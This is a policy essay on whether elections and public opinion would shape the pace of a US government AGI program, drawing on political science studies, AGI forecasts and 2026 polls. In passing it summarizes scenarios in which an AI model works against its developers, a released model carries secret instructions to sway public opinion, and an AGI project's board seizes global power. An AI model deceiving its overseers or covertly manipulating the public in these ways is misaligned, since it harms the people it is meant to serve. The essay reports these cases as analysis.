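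Prevention can become popular when people can see it. Healy and Malhotra give the example of airport security, on which the government spent heavily after September 11, 2001. A serious AI accident might similarly make a leader eager to be seen testing, perhaps to excess. The effect could be brief. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairs to levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. Attention had clearly shifted, though by less than these figures suggest, because the two questions differed.

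*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters do not value prevention. Healy and Malhotra observed votes without asking people what they wanted, so Gilens and colleagues asked them in two large national surveys. A large majority supported more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programs. Respondents preferred prevention to relief and rewarded prevention more when choosing between hypothetical candidates. Ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

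The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but rarely hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a new drainage channel may get no coverage. Politicians may also misread the public, since Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. If voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, a government could weaken the incentive to hurry by publicizing its safety work, for instance by announcing that testers had found a dangerous fault and engineers had fixed it. But admitting to the fault would be embarrassing, so most leaders would probably prefer to fix it quietly, and voters would not know to reward them.

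### Experienced voters are harder to impress

If elections strongly distorted policy everywhere, government deficits should rise sharply in election years. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political Budget Cycles in New versus Established Democracies*, looked for this pattern in 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001. They separated countries that had held competitive elections throughout the period from new democracies, for which they counted only the first four elections.

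In the new democracies, the deficit grew by about 0.9% of GDP in an election year. In the established ones it grew by about 0.1%, too little to distinguish from chance. Earlier researchers had found that deficits rose in election years across democracies generally, but the pattern disappeared once Brender and Drazen excluded the new ones. Countries' wealth, electoral systems and levels of democracy did not explain the difference.

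Brender and Drazen think experience is the explanation. In an established democracy, voters have seen election-year giveaways before, statisticians publish the accounts and journalists know how to read them, so politicians who expect to be caught have less reason to try. Brender and Drazen cite local elections in Israel, where voters were at first indifferent to deficits but were punishing mayors for them by 1998, after accounting standards had tightened and the local press had grown. Another study found that each additional election in Russian regions shrank the cycle by more than 30%.

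This is the strongest evidence against the idea that elections would hurry an AGI program, since the countries most likely to build one are established democracies. But the study measured total deficits, and Brender and Drazen add that leaders may still shift money towards whatever wins votes without increasing the total. Bringing a launch forward by three months might not change the deficit. A leader could do it by cancelling tests, which would save a little money.

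Experience with budgets would also probably not help voters judge AGI. Americans have lived through dozens of election-year budgets but have never seen an AGI launch. They would have no published accounts to check, few journalists who could tell a thorough safety test from a token one, and perhaps no access to the test results. In this area, voters in an old democracy would be about as inexperienced as voters in a new one. They might learn, as the Israelis did, but the Israelis took several elections to do so, and the most important launches could all happen within one or two terms.

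### An illustrative launch

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on timing. Suppose a launch before the election has a 0.6 probability of success, which gains 2 points of vote share. It also has a 0.1 probability of causing serious harm, which loses 20 points if it appears before the vote and nothing if it appears afterwards. Otherwise the launch doesn't affect the vote. Waiting until after the election neither wins nor loses votes.

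If s is the share of serious harm that would appear in time, the average gain from hurrying is

0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 × s = 1.2 − 2s

Hurrying gains 1.0 point if 10% of the harm appears before the election, breaks even at 60%, and loses 0.8 points at 100%. The launch is equally dangerous in all three cases, which differ only in when voters find out.

Now suppose voters dislike fast AI so much that the leader loses 1 point even after a successful launch. The first term becomes −0.6, and hurrying loses votes no matter how late the harm appears.

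| Share of harm that appears before the vote | A success wins 2 points | A success costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| 60% | 0.0 | −1.8 |
| 100% | −0.8 | −2.6 |

The average effect of hurrying on votes matters less to a leader who is about to lose. Suppose a leader expects 48.5% of the vote in a two-candidate race. Waiting means certain defeat, while hurrying offers a 60% chance of finishing with 50.5%. This is true even if all the harm from hurrying would appear before the election, in which case hurrying loses votes on average. A leader who expects 53% would win by waiting, so hurrying could only put that win at risk. But if successful launches lose votes, hurrying cannot help the trailing leader either.

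The argument therefore depends mainly on the assumptions that a successful launch wins votes and that most of the harm from haste stays hidden until after the election. It does not require voters to be forgetful, since Rogoff's model works without forgetful voters and the disaster study found little evidence of forgetting. The assumption about hidden harm is plausible for only some failures. A public system that gave dangerous advice might embarrass the government within hours, while one that helped someone develop a weapon, or that had learned to mislead its operators, might do no visible damage for years. Leaders can also reduce the chance that harm appears before the vote by launching three weeks ahead of it instead of six months.

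If the public wants caution, it is harder to assume that success wins votes. But people who think AI is moving too fast can still be grateful for a free tutor or a cure, so what they say about the pace is not enough to predict how they would vote after a launch.

Leaders might hurry an AGI project because they believed success would win votes, even if it would not. Brender and Drazen (2007), in *Electoral Fiscal Policy in New, Old, and Fragile Democracies*, report that voters in new democracies do not reward election-year deficits, although those are the countries where governments run them. If those governments are spending to win votes, it isn't working. A president could make the same mistake with an AGI launch, and would probably not find out until election night, when the system was already in use.

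## The case that voters would hardly matter

Both arguments so far assume that a leader would set the program's pace with voters in mind. Some AI forecasters instead expect a small group of officials to decide how fast to go, based mainly on what China is doing. They expect the most important choices to fall within a span of a year or two, possibly with no election in between. The program would then run at much the same speed whether voters were frightened or delighted.

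Few people argue directly that voters would hardly matter. The view is mostly implicit in scenarios, which are detailed stories about how AGI might arrive. Anyone writing one has to decide what part the public would play.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Voters play no part in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Project* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would have an AGI project under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. An "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, would begin in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less "voluntarily" rather than be formally nationalized, and to work for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

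In his account, the government acts once leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. A demonstration that a model can help novices make biological weapons might persuade them, as might the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. Congress would probably have to provide trillions of dollars. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's main officials, to avoid repeating the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. But he thinks a government project will be necessary "regardless of the Administration", so it would not matter much which party had won the last election.

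Aschenbrenner's best reason for expecting a few people to set the pace is the kind of decision they would face. He imagines an "insane year" in which the safety measurements on a new system look ambiguous, and the officials in charge are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. They would probably have to choose within days, using secret information and test results that few people could interpret. Public opinion could at most have shaped their general attitude beforehand.

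His main precedent, the American response to Covid, is weaker. The country's leaders ignored the virus until March 2020, then shut down the country and spent trillions within weeks, and he expects them to react to AGI just as suddenly. The response shows how fast a government can move, but not that voters were irrelevant. Congress approved payments to most households about seven months before a general election, and both parties had good reason to want the credit.

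Aschenbrenner's political predictions have also done worse so far than his technical ones, and the claim that voters would hardly matter is mostly a political prediction. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) compared his forecast with events up to May 21, 2026, and found most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure on track. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened its export controls. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may yet be right.

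### A committee of ten

The public plays a larger part in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), though rarely a decisive one. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that works under contract to the Defense Department and uses its own models to speed up its research. In July 2027, OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a cheap model. Only 25% of Americans approve of the company, while 60% disapprove. The White House knows how much people dislike AI. Officials offer job training and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and then "focus entirely on winning the arms race".

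In October someone leaks a memo from OpenBrain's safety researchers warning that its newest model, Agent-4, may be working against them. A backlash follows, Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The government amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Those who want to continue argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's leading company is only two months behind.

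In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. In the "slowdown" ending it votes 6–4 to slow down, partly because of "immense public pressure". The outcome depends on two of the ten members, and voters cannot directly remove any of the executives or employees on the committee. The leak and the backlash happen before the story splits, so the committee faces the same public anger in both endings but gives in to it in only one.

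In the race ending, the president ignores the public again a month later. China has fallen three months behind, its leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and most Americans favor negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders ask why anyone would stop while winning, and the president agrees. Fear of losing to China doesn't explain this choice well, since China was asking for a pause. People's last chance to keep control of their future probably passes in December 2027, eleven months before the presidential election. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not mention that election in this ending.

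### The 2028 election in the slowdown ending

The election does take place in the slowdown ending. After the committee's vote, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five rival companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. By March 2028, AI is the top issue for voters, most of them want it to stop, and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%. The vice president, who is running for president, avoids praising fast progress and campaigns on having prevented a dangerous superintelligence. All the candidates promise some mix of beating China and staying safe.

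The campaign does not slow the research. Superintelligence arrives in April, seven months before the election, while some safety researchers beg for more time. In May the public gets a smaller version with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. In July the United States and China agree to a treaty, partly because the public wants one, and the vice president rises in the polls. By September he leads by five points. His opponent wants Congress to control the AI rather than "an unelected committee". He replies that Congress would be much too slow. This satisfies most voters, and he wins easily.

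In this ending, voters help win the committee's vote and the treaty, and they change what politicians promise. But the election comes too late to affect how fast anyone builds superintelligence.

A scenario shows only what its authors find plausible, so none of this is evidence of what a real government would do. Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. A story with ten independent events, each 80% likely, would come true in full only about 11% of the time. The authors also said that 2027 was the most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

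The first guess in *AI 2027* was that public pressure would fail to change the committee's decision. The race ending, in which it fails, was written first and follows what seemed most plausible after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The other ending returns to the point where the story splits and follows what seemed most likely to let people stay in control. Public pressure changes the decision only in this second ending, which was written to reach a better outcome.

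### Whose wishes become policy

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found evidence that average Americans have little influence on ordinary policy. Page had earlier found, with Shapiro, that policy tended to move with opinion. The 2014 study used data on 1,779 issues between 1981 and 2002, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource. For each proposed change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, as well as where interest groups stood. They then checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

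When Gilens and Page looked at average citizens alone, the more those citizens favored a change, the more likely it was to happen, with a coefficient of 0.64. When they added affluent people and interest groups to the model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that when they get the policies they want, it is mostly because richer people want them too.

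The main criticism is that average and affluent Americans usually agree, so it is hard to tell whose wishes politicians are following. Bashir (2015) noted that the two groups' preferences had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. The correlation was still 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir then tested their method on artificial data with the same correlation, in which he set the influence of average citizens himself. When he gave them a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still put it near zero in over 20% of trials. He also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way roughly as often as the affluent. Gilens and Page's full model explained only about 7% of the variation in what governments did.

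Bashir's criticism shows that the study cannot establish that average voters have no influence, but it does not show that they have much. When at least 80% of middle-income people wanted a change, they got it only 47% of the time, and affluent people did little better, at 52%. Slowing an AGI program that was already running would be a change of this kind, so even strong public support might not be enough. The study's four-year deadline is also generous, since four years from now is December 2030, after Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence. Bashir's criticism concerns the two income groups, so it gives little reason to doubt the influence of interest groups. Companies building AGI under government contract would be an interest group with a great deal of money at stake.

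### AGI forecasts and the election calendar

The Congress that Americans elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027. The next federal general election is on November 7, 2028, when voters will choose a president, the whole House and about a third of the Senate. The Congress elected then takes office on January 3, 2029, and the president on January 20. Except in a few special elections, voters therefore cannot replace anyone in Congress or the White House for almost two years.

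Some prominent forecasts fall within that gap. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). His range runs from just before the 2028 presidential election to nine months after the inauguration.

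The Forecasting Research Institute reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records of prediction) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050.

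| Forecast or scenario | Date | Federal general elections before then |
|---|---|---|
| Legg: Minimal AGI (65% likely) | By the end of 2027 | None |
| *AI 2027*, race ending: last chance of human control | December 2027 | None |
| Hassabis: AGI | October 2028 to October 2029 | None or one |
| Aschenbrenner: superintelligence | By 2030 | One |
| Institute's superforecasters: AI outperforms top professionals | 2047 | Ten, including five presidential |
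| Institute's experts: AI outperforms top professionals | 2050 | Eleven, including six presidential |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. An AI could meet Legg's minimal standard and still perform worse than top professionals in many occupations, so he and the Institute's panel could both be right. The Institute also polled its panel in April and May, before the progress of the second half of 2026.

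If Legg is right, voters have already chosen everyone who will hold federal elected office when AGI arrives. Voters could still pressure these officials but not replace them. If Hassabis is right, the 2028 election could matter a great deal, though many of the decisions that set the pace would come before it. On a three-year schedule like Berg and Ho's, officials would be paying in 2027 and 2028 for a system they hoped to finish in 2029. AGI might also arrive in the ten weeks between the election and the inauguration, when a president voters had just replaced would still be in charge.

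If the Institute's dates are right, the public could change its mind several times and elect a new government each time. Anyone who still thinks voters would hardly matter would need a reason other than timing, such as secrecy or the power of interest groups.

### What a later election could still change

Waiting for an election could also leave the winner with fewer options. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asked whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt. The regime he considers would ban training runs above a set amount of computing and monitor large clusters of chips. It would work only as long as dangerous models need many chips.

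Developers need less computing each year to reach the same capability, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. In two years, around when the next president takes office, developers would need about 11,000 at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. Inspectors can probably find 11,000 chips in one place, but 28 would be much easier to hide. A finished model is even harder to control, because it can run on a few chips and nobody knows how to prove that its owner has deleted every copy. Barnett considers developing such a model almost impossible to reverse.

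Voters might also come to oppose a government that wanted to slow down, as they grow dependent on AI at work or attached to AI companions, although job losses or attacks using AI might push opinion the other way. A state AGI program would also make international restraint harder to agree on, because rival countries would accept it only if they could check that others were complying, and governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified laboratories.

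But a government can stop its own program at any time by switching off its data centers. Stopping everyone else gets harder, and voters who want AI as a whole to slow down need their government to do both. Barnett also thinks that nobody can identify a point of no return in advance, so nobody could tell voters which election would be the last to matter. He therefore wants governments to take less demanding steps early, such as tracking chips and making companies report what their models can do. The new Congress could pass laws like these in 2027, so his argument is as much a reason for voters to press their representatives now as to think they have no influence.

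In a more extreme case, the people running the program would no longer have to accept an election result. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how this could happen. Someone has to decide whom the first AGI will obey, and the obvious answer is the project's governing board. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every other military power and prevent anyone from building a rival system. The project would then become a de facto world government unless others stepped in quickly.

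Forethought thinks a company is the least likely to get this far, because its government has more physical power and can monitor it and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, though other countries could threaten war or cut off parts of the chip supply. Forethought would still prefer governments to lead, because democracy is the best system anyone has tested for controlling political power. It would want several democracies to run the project together under a temporary agreement that they would have to renegotiate after a set number of years. Renegotiating would be a little like an election, except that a board with so much power might refuse to do it. Each country's voters would also have less control over the pace than if their government ran the project alone.

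Forethought published the note as work in progress and holds its conclusions weakly. The argument works only if progress after AGI is very fast, lasts a long time and stays largely within one project. If rivals caught up within months, or shortages of chips and power slowed progress, the project's leaders would remain much easier to remove.

### Leaders who expect an election

The usual reply is that leaders act on the elections they expect, so voters influence them before polling day. On this view, the lack of a federal general election in 2027 matters less than it seems. Candidates for president will spend much of that year raising money and looking for popular positions. Every member of the House who wants another term will face voters in 2028, and President Trump's party will need a successor who can win. In *AI 2027*, the vice president changes his message months before anyone votes.

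Leaders can respond to voters without changing the program. In the scenario, the White House responds to the public in the summer of 2027 by offering job training while it keeps racing. This is a smaller concession than slowing down, and it might satisfy voters who mainly fear losing their jobs.

Real leaders may also press on despite public doubts. Niquette and Cook (2025) report in *AI is powering Trump's economy, but American voters are getting worried* that Trump was entering the 2026 election year determined to promote AI just as voters began to worry about it. He later ordered the pre-release security reviews, perhaps with voters in mind, but the reviews need not slow development.

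The prospect of an election also restrains leaders only if they think voters will still be unhappy on election day. In the slowdown ending, most Americans in March 2028 want AI to stop, but by November the country has a treaty, rapid growth and new medicines, and the vice president wins easily. A president who believed AGI would bring all this before the election would have little reason to slow the project in response to a 2027 opinion poll.

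## Whether the public's wish for slower AI is firm

Voters can slow a state AGI program only if they still want to after hearing what they would have to give up. Pollsters have often asked Americans about the pace of AI, and most respondents say it is too fast. Pollsters have asked less often what people would give up for a slower pace, and hardly ever about a government building advanced AI itself.

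### Three polls before the midterms

The most reliable recent figures come from a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, whereas many AI polls rely on people who sign up to take surveys online. The two organizations interviewed 2,140 adults online and by telephone on September 24–28, 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% thought it was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

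76% of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error is wider for a single party than for the whole sample, so Republicans may be about evenly divided. A Republican president who wanted a fast program would therefore displease a smaller share of their own voters than a Democratic president would.

The parties agreed much more on control. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half rated promoting innovation as that important, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

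Few people trusted politicians to act on this. 23% thought the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% preferred the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party. 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Voters who want slower AI have no party to reward if both seem equally bad. This lack of trust also gives either party an opening to take the cautious side, as the theory of party competition would predict, but by late September neither had convinced many voters that it had done so.

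*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a second poll that month, in which half of 1,502 registered voters said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults in the AP poll. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against in his failed run for Congress, commissioned the poll for his new organization. He had more reason than the AP to hope for a high number, so the sponsor's bias probably doesn't explain the gap. The gap may instead come from polling registered voters rather than adults, or from the answer choices. The AP's three answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody said they were unsure. If Bores's poll offered "unsure" as an answer, some people who would have told the AP "too fast" may have chosen it.

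The third poll was about a different question, whether companies should build superintelligent AI. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September and published the results in October. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Bryson Gillette had run an earlier survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

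A voter could oppose superintelligence and still be happy for today's chatbots to improve quickly. Another could think AI is moving too fast because of data centers or cheating in schools, without having thought about superintelligence. The percentages are similar, at 64 and 58, but they may represent quite different groups of people.

Pollsters and journalists often treat four separate attitudes as one: feeling that AI is moving too fast, supporting a particular limit on it, still supporting that limit after hearing its drawbacks, and caring enough about the issue to vote on it. People may hold one of these attitudes without holding the next.

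### Support for a specific limit

Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternative. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels. One option was to ban systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

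The pattern was the same for data centers. Support for banning a local data center was 57% when the alternative was to build it with no AI rules, but fell to 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and job protections. Many people who chose a ban seem to be rejecting the lack of rules, as the institute concludes.

Most polls that find majorities for a pause leave out the milder choice of setting standards. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 to halt advanced AI development until a new regulator had written rules, and to outlaw superintelligence permanently. The polling firm Data for Progress found that likely voters favored the proposal by 68% to 25%, Common Dreams reported. In a 2025 survey, 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers proved it safe, and only 5% wanted it built as quickly as possible, according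 to the Future of Life Institute. Some of those who favored a pause would presumably settle for standards if offered them.

The AI Policy Institute's respondents were not entirely consistent, though. They agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control over it. That result is too lopsided to be explained by people's tendency to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. Nobody has yet shown how to control such a system, so a government that took this demand literally would have to stop. Yet the same voters had rejected a ban by three to one. They may like the principle and dislike the word "ban", or assume that engineers could demonstrate control fairly soon.

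This gives the leader of a state program considerable freedom. Mandatory tests and a guaranteed off switch, which 86% wanted, would give most voters what they ask for, and neither would have to slow development much.

The general wish for rules seems durable. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* collects earlier polls. In May 2023, 72% wanted the government to regulate AI heavily or somewhat. In August 2024, 58% worried that regulation would not go far enough, and in April 2025, 69% said the government was not doing enough. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but most people wanted rules both before the recent AI breakthroughs and after the change of president.

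The public's wish for slower AI also holds up after people hear arguments against it. In February 2024, researchers at the University of Maryland briefed people on a proposal to make AI programs pass tests before banks, hospitals or employers could use them. Respondents judged arguments on both sides before giving a final answer. Majorities found four of the five opposing arguments convincing, yet 81% still supported the proposal. Ordinary polls don't present the other side first, so this result is better evidence of firmness than most of the higher percentages they report. But the proposal dealt with biased or faulty decisions in everyday life, and a program to build AGI would raise harder trade-offs.

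### What people would give up

In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Most people in both parties wanted to keep the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. SCSP was set up to strengthen American technology against rivals such as China, so it had little reason to want this result.

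That question asked people to give up little, however. Those who already think AI is moving too fast would see slower development as a benefit. "Maintain rules" also suggests keeping something familiar, and the pollsters did not say which rules they meant. The 80% figure shows that people don't value speed for its own sake, but it is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice for caution.

None of these pollsters asked the harder question of whether people would still want slower AI if it meant, for example, a cancer drug arriving three years late or a smaller pension fund because AI shares had fallen. The drawback they have tested most is losing ground to China.

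### When China enters the question

President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and a president defending a state program would probably make the same argument. Many Americans also want the United States to lead. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the country to lead the world in AI, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. Support appeared higher a year earlier, though the survey questions differed. Gallup found that 79% thought it important to have more advanced AI than other countries, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% answered above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10.

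Much of this apparent drop comes from which answers are counted as "important". Another 34% told Pew that American leadership was "somewhat" important, which brings the total to 77%, close to Gallup's result. Most Americans would like to be ahead of China, but many of them don't see it as urgent.

Respondents to the AP poll rated human control and competition separately, so they could call both very important. Polls that make respondents choose between the two, or that bring up China between questions, would be more useful to a government program that had to choose.

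| Survey | Stated cost of caution | Chose caution | Chose speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup and SCSP, 2025) | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| America's New Majority Project, first asking | None | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | China might lead | 50% | 33% |
| Public First | Countries like China take the lead | 35% | 43% |
| Change Research (April 2026) | Possibly ceding the lead to China | A majority | A minority |

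America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, put the same question to the same people twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limited rapid AI development. After the pollsters asked about the threat of China becoming the world leader, support for limits fell to 50%, while support for developing AI as fast as possible rose from 19% to 33%. One reminder about China moved roughly one person in seven, but limits remained the more popular choice. The pollsters raised only the best argument for speed, whereas in a real campaign the other side would be talking about accidents. Some respondents may also have guessed which answer the pollsters wanted.

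Surveys disagree on whether Americans would still favour caution on AI if America could lose its lead. In a survey by Public First, a polling company, 43% wanted the country to stay at the technological frontier and 35% wanted responsible development even if countries like China took the lead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reported that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. The wording may explain some of the conflict, because Public First asked people to imagine China in the lead, whereas Change Research said only that America might lose its position. Opinion could also have changed between the surveys, since Public First's is undated and may be older.

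Americans are harder to frighten with warnings about losing the lead in AI if they don't think their country has it. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, only 12% thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. Some Americans therefore want caution even though they already think China is ahead. But a president could also use that belief to argue for a crash program to catch up, and nobody seems to have tested which argument works better.

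GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 randomized experiment in which researchers told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read a short news article in which either a security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China or Elon Musk warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war. The official's message barely changed anyone's views, but Musk's warning made people less willing to invest in military AI. Respondents weakly supported both investing more and cooperating with China, and many saw no conflict between the two. The experiment offers only a little guidance, because it took place years before most people had used a chatbot and people in a real crisis would see more than one article.

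People are more willing to accept limits that bind both sides. The Maryland researchers asked about a treaty to ban weapons that choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Majorities of 60–64% found the opposing arguments convincing, including that a ban could give enemies the upper hand, but 74% still favored a treaty, according to CISSM, the university's center for security studies. Distrust could undermine a similar agreement on AGI. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government has much less reason to pause when it expects its rival to keep racing, and most voters seem to expect China to do so.

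### How much it weighs in a vote

AI came last among the 13 issues that voters in Bores's poll said they cared about. Gizmodo reported that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in another survey, but that it had risen faster than any other issue over the past year and had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Those respondents were worried mainly about jobs, so job training like that offered by the White House in *AI 2027* might satisfy many of them.

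People sound far more insistent when asked about AI on its own than when they rank it against other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in a Fox News poll of May 2026, 40% called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% very urgent. People can easily call an issue urgent when nobody asks them what should wait. A ranking forces them to choose, so it is the better guide to how they vote, although surveys of people who have just voted are better still.

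How much voters care about slowing AI can change faster than their preference for slowing it. Pollsters and commentators at The Argument say the danger from AI stays theoretical for voters who have not seen its effects firsthand. One of them worried that only a crisis would change that. In their surveys, most voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two industries most exposed to AI. If that pattern holds, a state AGI program might face little resistance until its systems began to replace people or cause accidents.

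The public's views are also less settled than large majorities suggest. The Associated Press found people under 30 more worried about the pace of AI than people over 60. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Both may be right, because the Associated Press asked about speed and the AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited or concerned. Politicians deciding which voters to please would still have conflicting evidence.

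### If the government were the builder

No published poll of Americans appears to include a question about whether their government should build AGI, or how fast. Nearly every poll question about superintelligence mentions companies, so some of the opposition may be to the companies rather than the technology. In that case, opposition might shrink if the government ran the project.

A Fox News poll found that voters now see Big Tech as a greater threat to the country than big government (*Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*). Respondents to an AI Policy Institute poll preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69% supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026). Support fell only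 to 64% when the pollsters attached Senator Sanders's name to the plan (TechRadar, 2026). Public stakes were also popular when a Republican backed them. In August 2025, after Trump announced that the government would take 10% of the chipmaker Intel, 62% said it should have a stake in national security firms that receive taxpayer support (The Washington Times, 2025).

But people can want a share of the profits without wanting officials to run a laboratory. Public First found only three policies that more people thought were a bad idea than a good one, and these included both banning new AI research and increasing government funding for it. The lack of support for more funding is a problem for a program that would need a great deal of public money.

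Americans also opposed the government's demand for more control over AI for military purposes. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a deadline to widen the military's access to them. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 53% said companies should be able to restrict how the government uses their technology, while 29% said they should have to give the military full access. Demand Progress (2026), an advocacy group, also found that 53% opposed forcing companies to give the military unrestricted access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) found that nearly half of voters sided with Anthropic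 over Hegseth.

Party loyalty probably shaped some of these answers. In ITIF's survey, 58% of Democrats but only 43% of Republicans supported the companies' right to set limits, and that gap might narrow or reverse under a Democratic president. Opinion of a state AGI program would therefore depend partly on who was running it, and could change as soon as a new president took office.

Gallup's survey suggests two more difficulties for a national program. Asked how the United States should develop AI, only 14% wanted the country to work independently. The most popular choice, at 42%, was working with a broad coalition of allies. The survey also found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, but only 48% wanted the government to test them. When the government is also the developer, its tests are much like a company's tests of its own product, which only 37% favored.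 Classifying the models would make it hard to bring in the outside experts whom people trust most.

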